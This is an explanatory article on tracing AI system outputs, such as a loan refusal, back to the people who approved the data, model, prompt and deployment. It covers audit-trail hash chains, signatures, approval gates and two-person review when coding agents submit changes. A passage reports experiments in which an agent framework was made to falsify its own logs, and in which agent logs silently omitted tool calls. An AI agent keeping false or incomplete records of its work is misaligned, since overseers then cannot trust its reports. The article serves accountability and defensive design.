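# Tracing AI Decisions to the People Who Approved Them

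## What does it mean to trace an AI output to the people who approved it?

Tracing an AI output means working backwards from something an AI system did, such as refusing a loan or deleting a file, to the human decisions that put the system in place and the people who had the authority to make them. The system consists of a model, which is the file of numerical weights that training produces, and a configuration. The configuration covers the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's input), the sampling settings, the sources from which the system retrieves documents, and its tools, filters and permissions. A deployment is a particular model and configuration running in a particular service for particular users. Different people usually decide on the model, the configuration and the deployment, often months apart and sometimes in different companies. An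 approver is a person with authority to permit a dataset, a model, a configuration, a deployment or a single action.

### Five approvals behind one refusal

Suppose a lender buys a language model from an outside developer, trains it further on its own old loan files, and uses it to accept or refuse applications. A self-employed electrician with an irregular income applies and sends two years of tax returns, which the lender's written policy accepts as proof of income. The system refuses her anyway. At least five people made decisions that led to the refusal.

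| Role | What this person permits | What this person did at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data approver | Use of a dataset for training | Allowed training on ten years of loan files, in which loan officers had often marked self-employed income as unverified |
| Model approver | Release of a trained model | Released the model after tests with the old system prompt |
| Configuration approver | A change to the prompt or other settings | Agreed to a new line telling the system to refuse when income is unverified; the old line sent such cases to a loan officer |
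| Deployment approver | Rollout to particular users | Extended the system from a pilot in two branches to all online customers |
| Case reviewer | A single decision | Confirmed the electrician's refusal after reading the one-line reason on the screen |

To trace the refusal, an investigator uses the time of the application to find out which deployment handled it, then identifies the exact model and configuration that were active, the approvals that covered them, and the people who gave those approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case at a fictitious bank, where a customer acts on a chatbot's advice about a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. The investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, how the bank had set its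 rollout controls, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, software logs, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. The paper proposes an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and decisions that makes later tampering detectable.

Definitions differ on how much a trace must contain. NIST, the US standards agency, has a narrow definition for security engineering, which Azarang quotes in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026). It requires that a security-relevant action can be traced to the entity on whose behalf it happens. Ojewale and colleagues want links from the outcome to design choices, data use and responsible parties. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll asks for even more in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), where he treats traceability as the way to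 put accountability into practice. He requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and to connect records of the system to the human understanding and decision processes behind it.

In the electrician's case, under NIST's wording, the lender only has to show that the system acted for the lending department, which software can log automatically. Under Kroll's, the lender also has to know what the configuration approver expected the new line to do, and somebody has to write that down.

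### Cause, approval, answerability and liability

If the trace succeeds and yields five names with dates, the lender knows who approved the things behind the refusal, but not yet what caused it, who should answer for it, or who is legally liable.

People often confuse these questions, especially, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, responsibility and liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility": causing an event, having a role with tasks or duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Approving things is a role, the second of these senses. On the paper's account, liability requires a legal duty and blame requires a moral duty or standard, but neither is sufficient.

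Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes with the NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. In the electrician's case, the model labels her income unverified because of the old loan files, and the new line in the prompt turns that label into a refusal. Both are causes because, together with the rest of the set-up, they are enough to produce the refusal, and it would not have happened if either were missing. An engineer can check this by running the application again with the old prompt, and then with a model that has not learned from those files. A list of approvals cannot replace this experiment and may even omit the cause, since an outside developer can update a model without anyone at the lender approving anything. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes this situation, in which the provider's routine update changes how the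 system behaves while the formal process still points to the original authorisation.

Who should answer for an AI output depends on the relationship between the parties. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) defines accountability as one party being answerable to another for certain outcomes, and uses credit scoring to show how its scope can vary. The question may be whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default, whether it works properly when loan officers and applicants use it, or whether lending as a whole discriminates unduly. The configuration approver might owe the head of lending an explanation for one line of text, while the lender owes the electrician an explanation for the refusal.

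Whether the configuration approver also deserves blame depends on further facts. Porter and colleagues require that the person caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or standard of care. A dated signature establishes little of this. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines nine events in AI-assisted software work, including approvals and merges of code, and finds that their records show that an action took place but never that anyone performed a check. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) separates authority, the formal right to trigger a decision, from capacity, the ability to reconstruct in the time available what the decision rests on and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. If no one tested the new line on irregular incomes, and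 no one had time to, the lender may have a responsibility vacuum despite its five approvers. One could reasonably object that this alone does not excuse the approvers, because they still chose to sign without the means to judge.

Legal liability has its own rules. In the common-law systems that Porter and colleagues describe, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm within the scope of that duty. A signed approval may help to prove the duty, but it does little to prove the breach because it doesn't show how careful the approver was. Employers can also be liable for their employees' wrongs. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible in this way without having contributed to the outcome.

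### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation collectively. Thompson thought both distort the notion of responsibility, and preferred to ask which people caused the outcome and did so of their own will.

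At the lender, the model approver tested the model when the label "unverified" only meant that a loan officer would take a look. The configuration approver read one new line and found it sensible. Both can truthfully say that their own part was in order, but nobody was responsible for reviewing the two parts together.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in the 1990s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case on a radiation-therapy machine that injured and killed patients, lists the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands, "bugs" that people come to accept as a fact of life, the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership of software without liability for it. All four are easy to imagine in the lender's reply to the electrician.

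Kroll illustrates the problem of many hands with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency lost in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine that had no use after liftoff crashed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format. The standby copy had already crashed running the same computation. The rocket then steered by bad data, veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Programmers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers could have exposed the fault beforehand, but each group considered only its own part from its own perspective, and no individual bore direct responsibility afterwards.

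*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues that the problem is less hopeless than it sounds. Whether a failure can be traced to an individual depends much on how it is described. There may be no one person responsible for the environmental harm from a huge oil spill, but there may well be one responsible for failing to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. Executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake even if they did not foresee it, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. Thompson faults the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for sentences such as "information was not shared", because readers cannot learn from them whose job to redesign.

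A good trace helps most here, because it lets the lender replace "the AI made an error" with "nobody tested the new line on applicants with irregular incomes", a failure somebody could have prevented. Thompson concedes, however, that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation is built and answer for defects they leave in place. He admits the irony that this adds yet more hands. At the lender, it could mean a new post whose holder answers for how models and prompts work together.

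### Gates, hashes, signatures and attestations

A trace can find only approvals that exist. Organisations therefore set up approval gates, points that work may not pass until someone has given a specified approval. Suppose the lender's handbook forbids changing the prompt without the configuration approver's consent, but an engineer with access to the file edits it anyway and the change goes live. The handbook rule is a process gate, which people are instructed to respect but are technically able to skip. With a technical gate, the server would refuse to load the prompt unless the configuration approver had consented to that exact text. The engineer could still edit the file, but the change would not reach customers. A technical gate would not have helped the electrician, because every approver in her case had consented.

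Azarang grades the gates in a release process from 0 to 4. At level 0 there is no gate. At level 1 an authorized person must approve the release but needs no evidence, and at level 2 an automated check must pass. Level 3 ties the check's result to the exact content checked, and at level 4 the person's approval also refers to that content. Azarang does not claim that level 2 is safer than level 1, because they guard against different failures. The scale also does not measure how much thought went into an approval. Levels 3 and 4 depend on identifying the exact content, which software does with three tools.

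A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file, whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model. The same file always gives the same hash, and Barker explains in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* that any change to the content will almost certainly change the hash. A hash therefore identifies a file more reliably than its name does, since someone can edit the file called "loan prompt, version 12" without renaming it. Azarang found a release record in which every hash was correct but the name of the release had been wrong twelve times in a row.

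A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given piece of content, and that others can check with a matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party, so the signatory cannot easily disown it later. However, the signature identifies only the key, so if the configuration approver leaves the key on a shared computer, a colleague can use it to produce a signature that looks exactly like the approver's.

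Digital signatures can also become less secure over time. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They see no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards, which include two signature schemes from August 2024, are unaffected. A lender that may have to prove ten years from now who signed a prompt has good reason to use one of those schemes.

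A bare signature on a file could mean "I wrote this" or "this is fit for customers", so the signer and the checker have to agree beforehand which it is. An attestation states the meaning in a form that a machine can read. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, describes the components of an attestation: a subject, which identifies the content, usually by its hash; a predicate, which holds the claim about the content; and a signature, which shows who is making the claim. For the lender's prompt, the subject would be the hash of the text, the predicate would be that the configuration approver had permitted it for online loan decisions on a certain date, and the signature would come from that approver's key. The server at the technical gate computes the prompt's hash, looks for an attestation with the same hash, and checks that the signature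 belongs to someone entitled to give it. If the engineer has changed even a comma since the approval, the hashes differ and the prompt does not load.

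## What has to be recorded to show who approved what?

A server checking the lender's prompt needs only the attestation for that text. Someone investigating the electrician's complaint months later also needs the other approvals, the tests and releases they concerned, and the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to hold all of this in one place and published a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design.

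### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters run inside the software that trains, tests, releases and runs the model. They write a record of each event, such as when a training run ends or a new prompt goes live. Emitters cannot record why a committee accepted a dataset, so people enter their decisions themselves. The library has a command-line tool for this, which asks for the required details and adds the answers to the same file as the automatic records.

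The store layer accepts new records only at the end of the log and makes changes to old ones detectable. The use layer lets auditors check the log for alterations, filter it by model or period, compare two releases and export extracts. The log can also record each export, so a later reader can see who looked at what.

Every record has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free field for details, the hash of the previous record and the record's own hash. A signature is optional. All teams must use the same identifiers. If the training team calls the model "loan-final" and the operations team calls it "prod-7", it can be impossible to trace the refusal to the people who gave the approvals, even when the log contains every approval.

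Ojewale and colleagues provide three types of event for human decisions. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within a limited time or scope. For example, the lender might waive its test on rare types of income for a 60-day pilot in two branches. An attestation event is a person's statement that something is true, such as that the lender's privacy notice allows it to train on old loan files. Unlike the attestations in SLSA's framework, it doesn't need a cryptographic signature.

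Each of these events must name the decision's owner, give a rationale or statement, identify the models, datasets or deployments it applies to, state any constraints, and refer to supporting documents such as test reports. For the new line in the lender's prompt, the rationale might be "loan officers spend too long on unverified incomes" and the constraint "personal loans only". The rationale answers Kroll's question about what the approver expected. The constraint lets an investigator check whether a later rollout went further than the approver allowed.

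No finished standard prescribes these fields yet. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI system logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. EU law requires event logging in high-risk systems but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### The lender's log in six records

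The lender's log might contain these entries by the time the system refuses the electrician on 17 June. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

| No. | Date | Event | Actor | What it covers | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Feb | Approval | Data approver | Training on dataset D4, ten years of loan files | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 20 Mar | Evaluation | Test software | Model M7, trained on D4, tested with prompt 11 | a41f | 7c02 |
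| 3 | 24 Mar | Approval | Model approver | Release of M7 | 7c02 | e95b |
| 4 | 12 May | Approval | Configuration approver | Prompt 12, with the new line | e95b | 30d8 |
| 5 | 2 June | Approval | Deployment approver | M7 with prompt 12 for all online customers | 30d8 | b6e4 |
| 6 | 3 June | Rollout changed | Release software | M7 with prompt 12 live for all online customers | b6e4 | 19af |

The program computes each hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash. For record 4, h₄ = SHA-256(record 4, h₃), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and h₃ is e95b. Record 1 has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word GENESIS in place of a previous hash. Since h₄ depends on h₃, and h₃ on h₂, the last hash depends on everything in the log.

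The investigator first recomputes all the hashes to check that they still match. She then finds the last rollout before 17 June, record 6, which names M7 and prompt 12. Searching for those two identifiers, she finds the approvals in records 3, 4 and 5. The evaluation in record 2 refers to dataset D4, and record 1 shows who approved that dataset. The case reviewer's name comes from the loan service's log of individual applications, which Ojewale and colleagues would link to the audit trail.

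The search also shows that the only recorded evaluation of M7 used prompt 11. Either nobody tested the model with prompt 12, or somebody did and left no record. To find out which, the investigator has to ask the people involved, whom she can now identify from the search.

### Backdated approvals

Suppose instead that nobody approved prompt 12 in May. Record 4 does not exist, and record 5 contains the hash of record 3, e95b. After the complaint, someone inserts an approval dated 12 May between them. Record 5 still contains e95b instead of the new record's hash, so a program that replays the chain reports a break there. Changing the date on an existing record has the same effect, because its hash changes while the next record still contains the old one.

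A forger can avoid the break by adding the false approval at the end of the log. All the hashes are then correct, and only the record's position reveals the forgery, since a record dated 12 May comes after one dated 3 June. The library's checking function, as Ojewale and colleagues describe it, replays the hashes, so the lender would have to add a date check. The dates must also come from a clock that the approvers cannot set.

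Auditors at Deloitte in Ontario changed the clocks on their computers to override a date control in the audit software and backdate their sign-offs, according to CPA Ontario (2023), which regulates accountants in the province. Between November 2016 and May 2018 they backdated over 930 working papers in at least 39 audits, and Deloitte paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs. The CPA Ontario settlement records that the firm called the practice "Clock Adjusting". In March 2018, according to Canada's audit regulator CPAB, the firm introduced a way to stop staff from changing the date settings. A hash chain would not have been enough, because the false date was already in the sign-off when the auditor made it.

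### When one party controls the whole log

An administrator who can write to the entire file can insert a false approval and recalculate the hashes of every later record so that the chain is still consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with an anchor outside it. The anchor is a copy of the latest hash, kept where the administrator cannot change it. If the lender had sent the hash 19af to an outside timestamping service on 3 June, the rewritten log would no longer match it.

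If the configuration approver signs her approvals with her own key, the administrator cannot forge them. He can still delete a genuine approval, and she can still sign a false date. A signed receipt helps against deletion. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype in which the logging software returns a signed receipt for each record. Whoever keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. An approver who fears being blamed for someone else's decision has good reason to keep her receipts.

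Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a plain hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The chain exposed every reordering, but only nine out of ten edits and nine out of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record, because no later record contains its hash. It also missed all ten forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is internally consistent. Grouping the records and fixing a joint hash for each group exposed the changes to the last record. The researchers detected the forks only when they compared the groups with hashes they had published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite.

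Most organisations do not need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten sufficient for internal audits, and think two companies that have agreed on an auditor may be better off with a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public append-only list of hashes). A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. Cloud providers already offer something in between. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly file containing the hashes of the latest log files and the signature of the previous hourly file. This suits a dispute between the lender and the electrician, but not one in which Amazon is a party.

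The interval between anchors also matters, because anyone who takes over the log can rewrite any entries that have not yet reached the outside party. In the cost estimates of Bindschaedler and colleagues, a group of 100 events at one event per second leaves a gap of 100 seconds. A lender that records three approvals a week would take more than seven months to fill such a group, so it should anchor its approvals on a fixed schedule, such as every night.

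### Why existing records are not enough

Many organisations already use experiment trackers, which log the data, code version, settings and scores of each training run. At the lender, a tracker would show that M7 was trained on dataset D4, but not who allowed the use of D4 or under what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues say this is because trackers are designed to help developers reproduce results.

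A model card describes a model's abilities, tests and limits, usually at the time of release. The lender's card for M7 would date from March and could not mention a prompt that went live in June. The draft AI documentation templates that NIST published in July 2026 have a similar gap. They cover datasets and models but leave entire systems to future work. As Zhao points out, they therefore have no defined field for approval gates.

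A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. If one of them turns out to be faulty, the lender can use the list to quickly find every product that contains it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, observe that such a list cannot show who or what introduced a change, or whether a person reviewed it. All these documents are still worth keeping, because an approval can refer to them as the evidence the approver relied on.

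### Linking AI coding sessions to the code they produce

Tracing a change becomes harder when an AI system wrote it. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Version control, the software that tracks changes to code, stores each change as a commit under an author's name. The commit does not show which model wrote the code, what instructions it had or which tools it called.

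Their proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, adds this information. While a coding agent works, a separate program records a log of the session, consisting of the prompts, the agent's written reasoning and replies, and its tool calls with their results. The program sends the log to a registry that the agent cannot reach. When someone commits the code, the program signs a statement in the same general format as SLSA's attestations. The statement's subject is the hash of the commit. Its predicate lists the sessions that affected the commit, with the hash and location of each log. It also records the model, the process's start and end times, and an owner. A reader can then trace a commit to every session behind it, or a compromised tool to every commit it affected.

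The general format requires an owner and makes reviewers optional. One of the four profiles, for a developer who works alongside the agent, requires a reviewer, but the filled-in example lists the same person as owner and reviewer. In the example for an agent that handles support cases, the owner is a team address, support-platform@myorg.com. The recording program signs the statement, and the owner and reviewers are named in it but do not sign. An organisation that wants to trace code to an individual who reviewed it would have to add its own rules requiring a named person as owner, a different person as reviewer, and the reviewer's own signature.

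Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code packages, and a registry of this kind is central to their design. They describe the components but report no results from running the system, so it is unknown how often sessions go unrecorded or how much work the scheme would create for developers.

### Records that cross company boundaries

The lender bought its base model from an outside developer, so some of the decisions that matter are recorded in the developer's log. The developer is unlikely to hand over its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish signed pointers and summaries instead. A signed pointer gives the log's location and the identifying numbers of the log and the event. The summary contains a few fields that are harmless to disclose, such as the model version, the file hashes and a general statement about testing.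 The lender copies both into its own log when it selects the model. If a regulator later asks about the base model, the lender can show which of the developer's records it relied on, and the developer cannot replace that record with another unnoticed.

The pointer helps only if the record it points to still exists and the developer is willing or obliged to disclose it. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same point about published hashes, which prove that a record existed but do not reveal its content. The lender's purchase contract should therefore specify how long the developer must keep the records and who may see them.

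Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's content with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. However, the software derives the keys for each group of records from a common key, and a court that obtains the common key can decrypt every record in the group.

### Privacy and storage

An audit log should last for years, but data protection law may require the lender to delete an applicant's details much sooner. *aiAuthZ* computes the chain from hashes of the content so that the content can be deleted. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds the redaction to the log. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows that each decision was made and what the outcome was. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who also propose deleting data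 by destroying its encryption keys, leave open whether this satisfies the EU's data protection regulation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also recommends publishing only hashes and keeping sensitive material private.

The approvers have privacy interests too. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which designs a ledger for public participation in AI governance, warns that signatures can expose people to coercion, so it lets them sign under a pseudonym. This would work at the lender if the compliance office kept a list matching pseudonyms to real names, though every trace would then depend on that list. Ojewale and colleagues add that audit logs must not become a pretext for monitoring staff, and that access to the logs should also be recorded.

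The records need little storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a record with all protections took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging, so a million records would fill about half a gigabyte. The protections added roughly 0.05 milliseconds per event at the median. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain.

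Making sure a record survives a crash takes more time. Beshane found that a logging system took about 0.14 milliseconds per request if it replied before the record was safely on disk, and 16 milliseconds if it waited, which cut its capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. For approvals, which people give a few times a week, the lender should always wait. The choice is harder for millions of individual loan decisions, because waiting slows the system, but without it a crash could erase a record that an applicant later needs.

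### What a log cannot show

A hash chain protects whatever is in the log, whether or not it is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a program that lets a language model edit code and records what happens. They added a hash chain to Aider and made it falsify its own records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which Aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

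Records can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as released and found that its logs omitted some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model made several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, but the log still looked orderly.

Careful reading does not reliably uncover such faults. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, the best AI model at telling altered records from genuine ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Checking against a second, independent log, which recorded all traffic between the software and the model from outside, worked much better. On a fresh set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing the two accounts exposed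 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

The lender could apply the same idea to its prompts by having one team log the approvals and the server's operators separately log the hash of every prompt the server loads. A loaded prompt without an approval would then stand out. Zhao shows that a single unapproved change is enough to refute the claim that a person approves every change, as long as the log of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have revealed any exception. The lender also has to be sure that an approval is really missing before it counts a change as unapproved. If a storage failure destroyed the approvals for the week of the change, the lender should conclude that nobody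 can tell whether the change was approved.

A second log does little to expose a false statement by a person. If the configuration approver writes that she tested the new line on irregular incomes, the record will contain that claim whether or not it is true. The investigator can only look for traces that a real test would have left, such as an evaluation record with prompt 12.

The order of events also does not establish causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. To find the cause, an engineer still has to rerun the electrician's application with the old prompt. The log identifies which versions to use, but a deleted file cannot be recovered from its hash, so the lender must also have kept the model and both prompts.

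## Can software refuse to run a model or setting that nobody approved?

With a complete log, the lender can find out in July who approved a prompt in May, but by then the system has already turned down the electrician. A technical gate works earlier, by preventing anything that lacks the required approvals from starting. Google has used one for ordinary software for years. Similar tools exist for AI models, but they are less mature and few organisations use them.

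### How Google checks a program before it starts

Google named its gate Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that runs Google's software, including Search, Maps and YouTube. It starts more than four billion containers (packages holding a program and what it needs to run) a week, as Lees and Chuvakin report in *How Google Does It* (2025). The gate is there to prevent any one employee, or an outsider using that employee's account, from reaching user data alone. A change normally passes through these steps:

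1. An engineer proposes the change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the affected system must agree.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a runnable program. It also signs a statement listing the source files, the build settings and the hash of the result, so Google can trace the program back to the reviewed code.
3. An engineer asks Borg to run the program as a particular service. Every service has its own identity, and only the staff responsible for the service can start programs under that identity.
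4. Borg's central controller compares the request with the service's policy, a list of conditions for the program and its settings. If the request meets them, the controller issues cryptographic credentials, which the program uses to prove its identity to other services. Otherwise the program does not start.
5. At least once a day, another process compares the running programs with the current policy and alerts the owners to any violation.

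The fourth step is effective because a program needs the credentials to access user data. Someone who starts an unapproved program elsewhere therefore gains little. The check applies even to engineers who are authorized to run the service. If the lender copied this design, its loan system would need credentials to read applications. An engineer could still start a copy with an unapproved prompt, but that copy would not receive any applications.

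The owners of a service write its policy, and any change to the policy needs its own review. An engineer therefore cannot loosen the rules and then release unreviewed code unless a colleague approves the looser rules. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, and that both the code and the configuration come from the reviewed repository.

The rule on configuration is especially important for AI. Google reviews deployment settings the same way as code, down to single command-line options. At the lender, one new line in a prompt led to the refusal while the program and the model stayed the same, so a gate that checked only code would have let the change through. The prompt also has to be in the files the gate inspects, because if the loan system fetches it from a database after starting, anyone who can edit the database can change the prompt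 without triggering a check.

Google allows looser policies, or no gate at all, for services without sensitive data. In rare cases a service can opt out of the check at the start, leaving only the daily check, which alerts the owners but doesn't shut anything down. Code from outside developers is another weak point, because Google often lacks the same review controls for every change they make. The lender has the same problem with the base model it bought.

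Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit some work, notably the iterative development of machine learning code. It uses other controls there but does not name them. A researcher may change and rerun the training code twenty times in a day, and most of the resulting models never reach a customer. Having a colleague approve each run would take a lot of time and protect few people, so the lender should put its main gate at the point where somebody wants to use one of those models on customers. The data approval has to come before the first training run, because training uses customers' files even if the lender never releases the model.

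### Emergency overrides

During an outage, waiting for a review can do more harm than running unreviewed code, so a Google developer can set an emergency flag that bypasses the check, but must submit a justification. The gate logs the details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for programs started with the flag. The flag also lets Google release software when the gate has broken down.

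An override turns a technical gate into a process gate while it lasts, so the check then depends largely on whether the people notified look into it. The lender can reduce the need for overrides by keeping the approvals for its previous model and prompt in force. If prompt 12 causes trouble on a Friday night, the engineer on call can then go back to prompt 11 without an override.

### Two-person approval in SLSA

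Google published the ideas behind its gate as SLSA in 2021, according to its white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, added a "source track" on how organisations write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, which are separate from Azarang's grades for release gates.

At level 1, the organisation keeps its code in a version control system. At level 2, the system also preserves the full history and issues tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when. At level 3, it also enforces the organisation's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests, and documents that the rules were continuously in force. If someone switches a rule off and on again, the period of continuous enforcement restarts. Level 4 adds two-party review.

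The rule at level 4 is that two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch, such as the official version of the code. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Further conditions apply:

- The approval must cover the final revision. If the engineer edits the prompt after the configuration approver has agreed to it, the edit needs a review too.
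- The approval holds for one context, such as one branch of one repository. By the same logic, consent to a prompt for the lender's two-branch pilot would not extend to its online service.
- The system must show reviewers clearly what will change if they accept.
- The organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates software libraries. No single person may be able to influence the robot's identity or code.

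The third condition is easy to meet for a prompt, since the system can highlight the new line. A comparison of two models would show billions of changed numbers, and a reviewer couldn't tell from them how the model treats self-employed applicants. The model approver has to rely on test results instead, so the approval should refer to both the model and those results.

SLSA's developers at first left out two-party review because they could not agree on it. SLSA (2025) explains that they returned to it because it is the strongest control against many attempts to tamper with source code. They made it the highest level because a project with a single maintainer can hardly comply. To limit the work, they suggested that reviewers concentrate on security-relevant properties. This would be too narrow for the lender, whose new line was secure but wrong for the electrician.

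Exemptions can defeat the rule. In an example from SLSA's list of threats, an organisation requires a second person to review everything except documentation, which it defines as files ending in ".md". An attacker names a malicious program "help.md" and adds it without that review. The lender would make a similar mistake if it classed prompts as text that needs no review.

### Does an engineer with a coding agent count as two people?

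Suppose an engineer at the lender asks a coding agent to rewrite part of the prompt. The agent submits the new version under its own account as a pull request, a proposed change that awaits approval, and the engineer approves it. The record shows two accounts, but the same engineer requested and approved the change.

Under SLSA's rule this counts as one person, because only humans can be trusted persons. The list of threats describes the same trick with a robot account and recommends either barring robots from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviews. For changes that a robot submits, it advises two-person review "ignoring the robot". GitHub, a widely used platform for storing code, describes a similar rule for its coding agent in *Review output from Copilot*. When Copilot finishes a task, it asks a person for a review. If the repository requires approvals, that person's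 approval does not count, and someone else must approve the pull request.

An agent that takes instructions from one engineer should not qualify for the exemption for trusted robots. An organisation might argue that it does, because prompting an agent does not alter the agent's own code. But the rule is meant to stop one person from making changes alone, and the engineer who prompts the agent largely determines what it writes.

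Even when a second person reviews a change, the review can be weaker than it was for handwritten code. An engineer knows what is in a change she wrote herself, but she may never have read one that she prompted an agent to write. Her colleague is then the only human who has looked at it. Requiring two reviewers, the other combination that SLSA allows, would solve this.

Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number a change requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and the approval lapses when someone adds new commits. Where a repository requires one approval, an engineer's change could then be merged without a second person's approval, which SLSA's level 4 does not permit unless an exemption applies. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and the lender should leave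 its prompts off that list.

A related setting requires a human to approve automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, before they run on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this default protects against security risks but slows down testing, so repository administrators may now switch it off.

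The number of approvers also shouldn't depend on whether a change has an AI label, because the label can be wrong. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in the code editor VS Code that wrongly labelled code as co-written by Copilot. If the lender requires two humans to approve every change, it doesn't have to rely on the labels.

### Whose signature is on a model?

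To apply the same method to a model, the gate must be able to identify the model. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing all of these files together. The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged.

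The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how that service works. The training software gets a certificate that names either a developer or the automated training job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and the certificate, so a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. The training code can sign a model automatically whenever it saves one.

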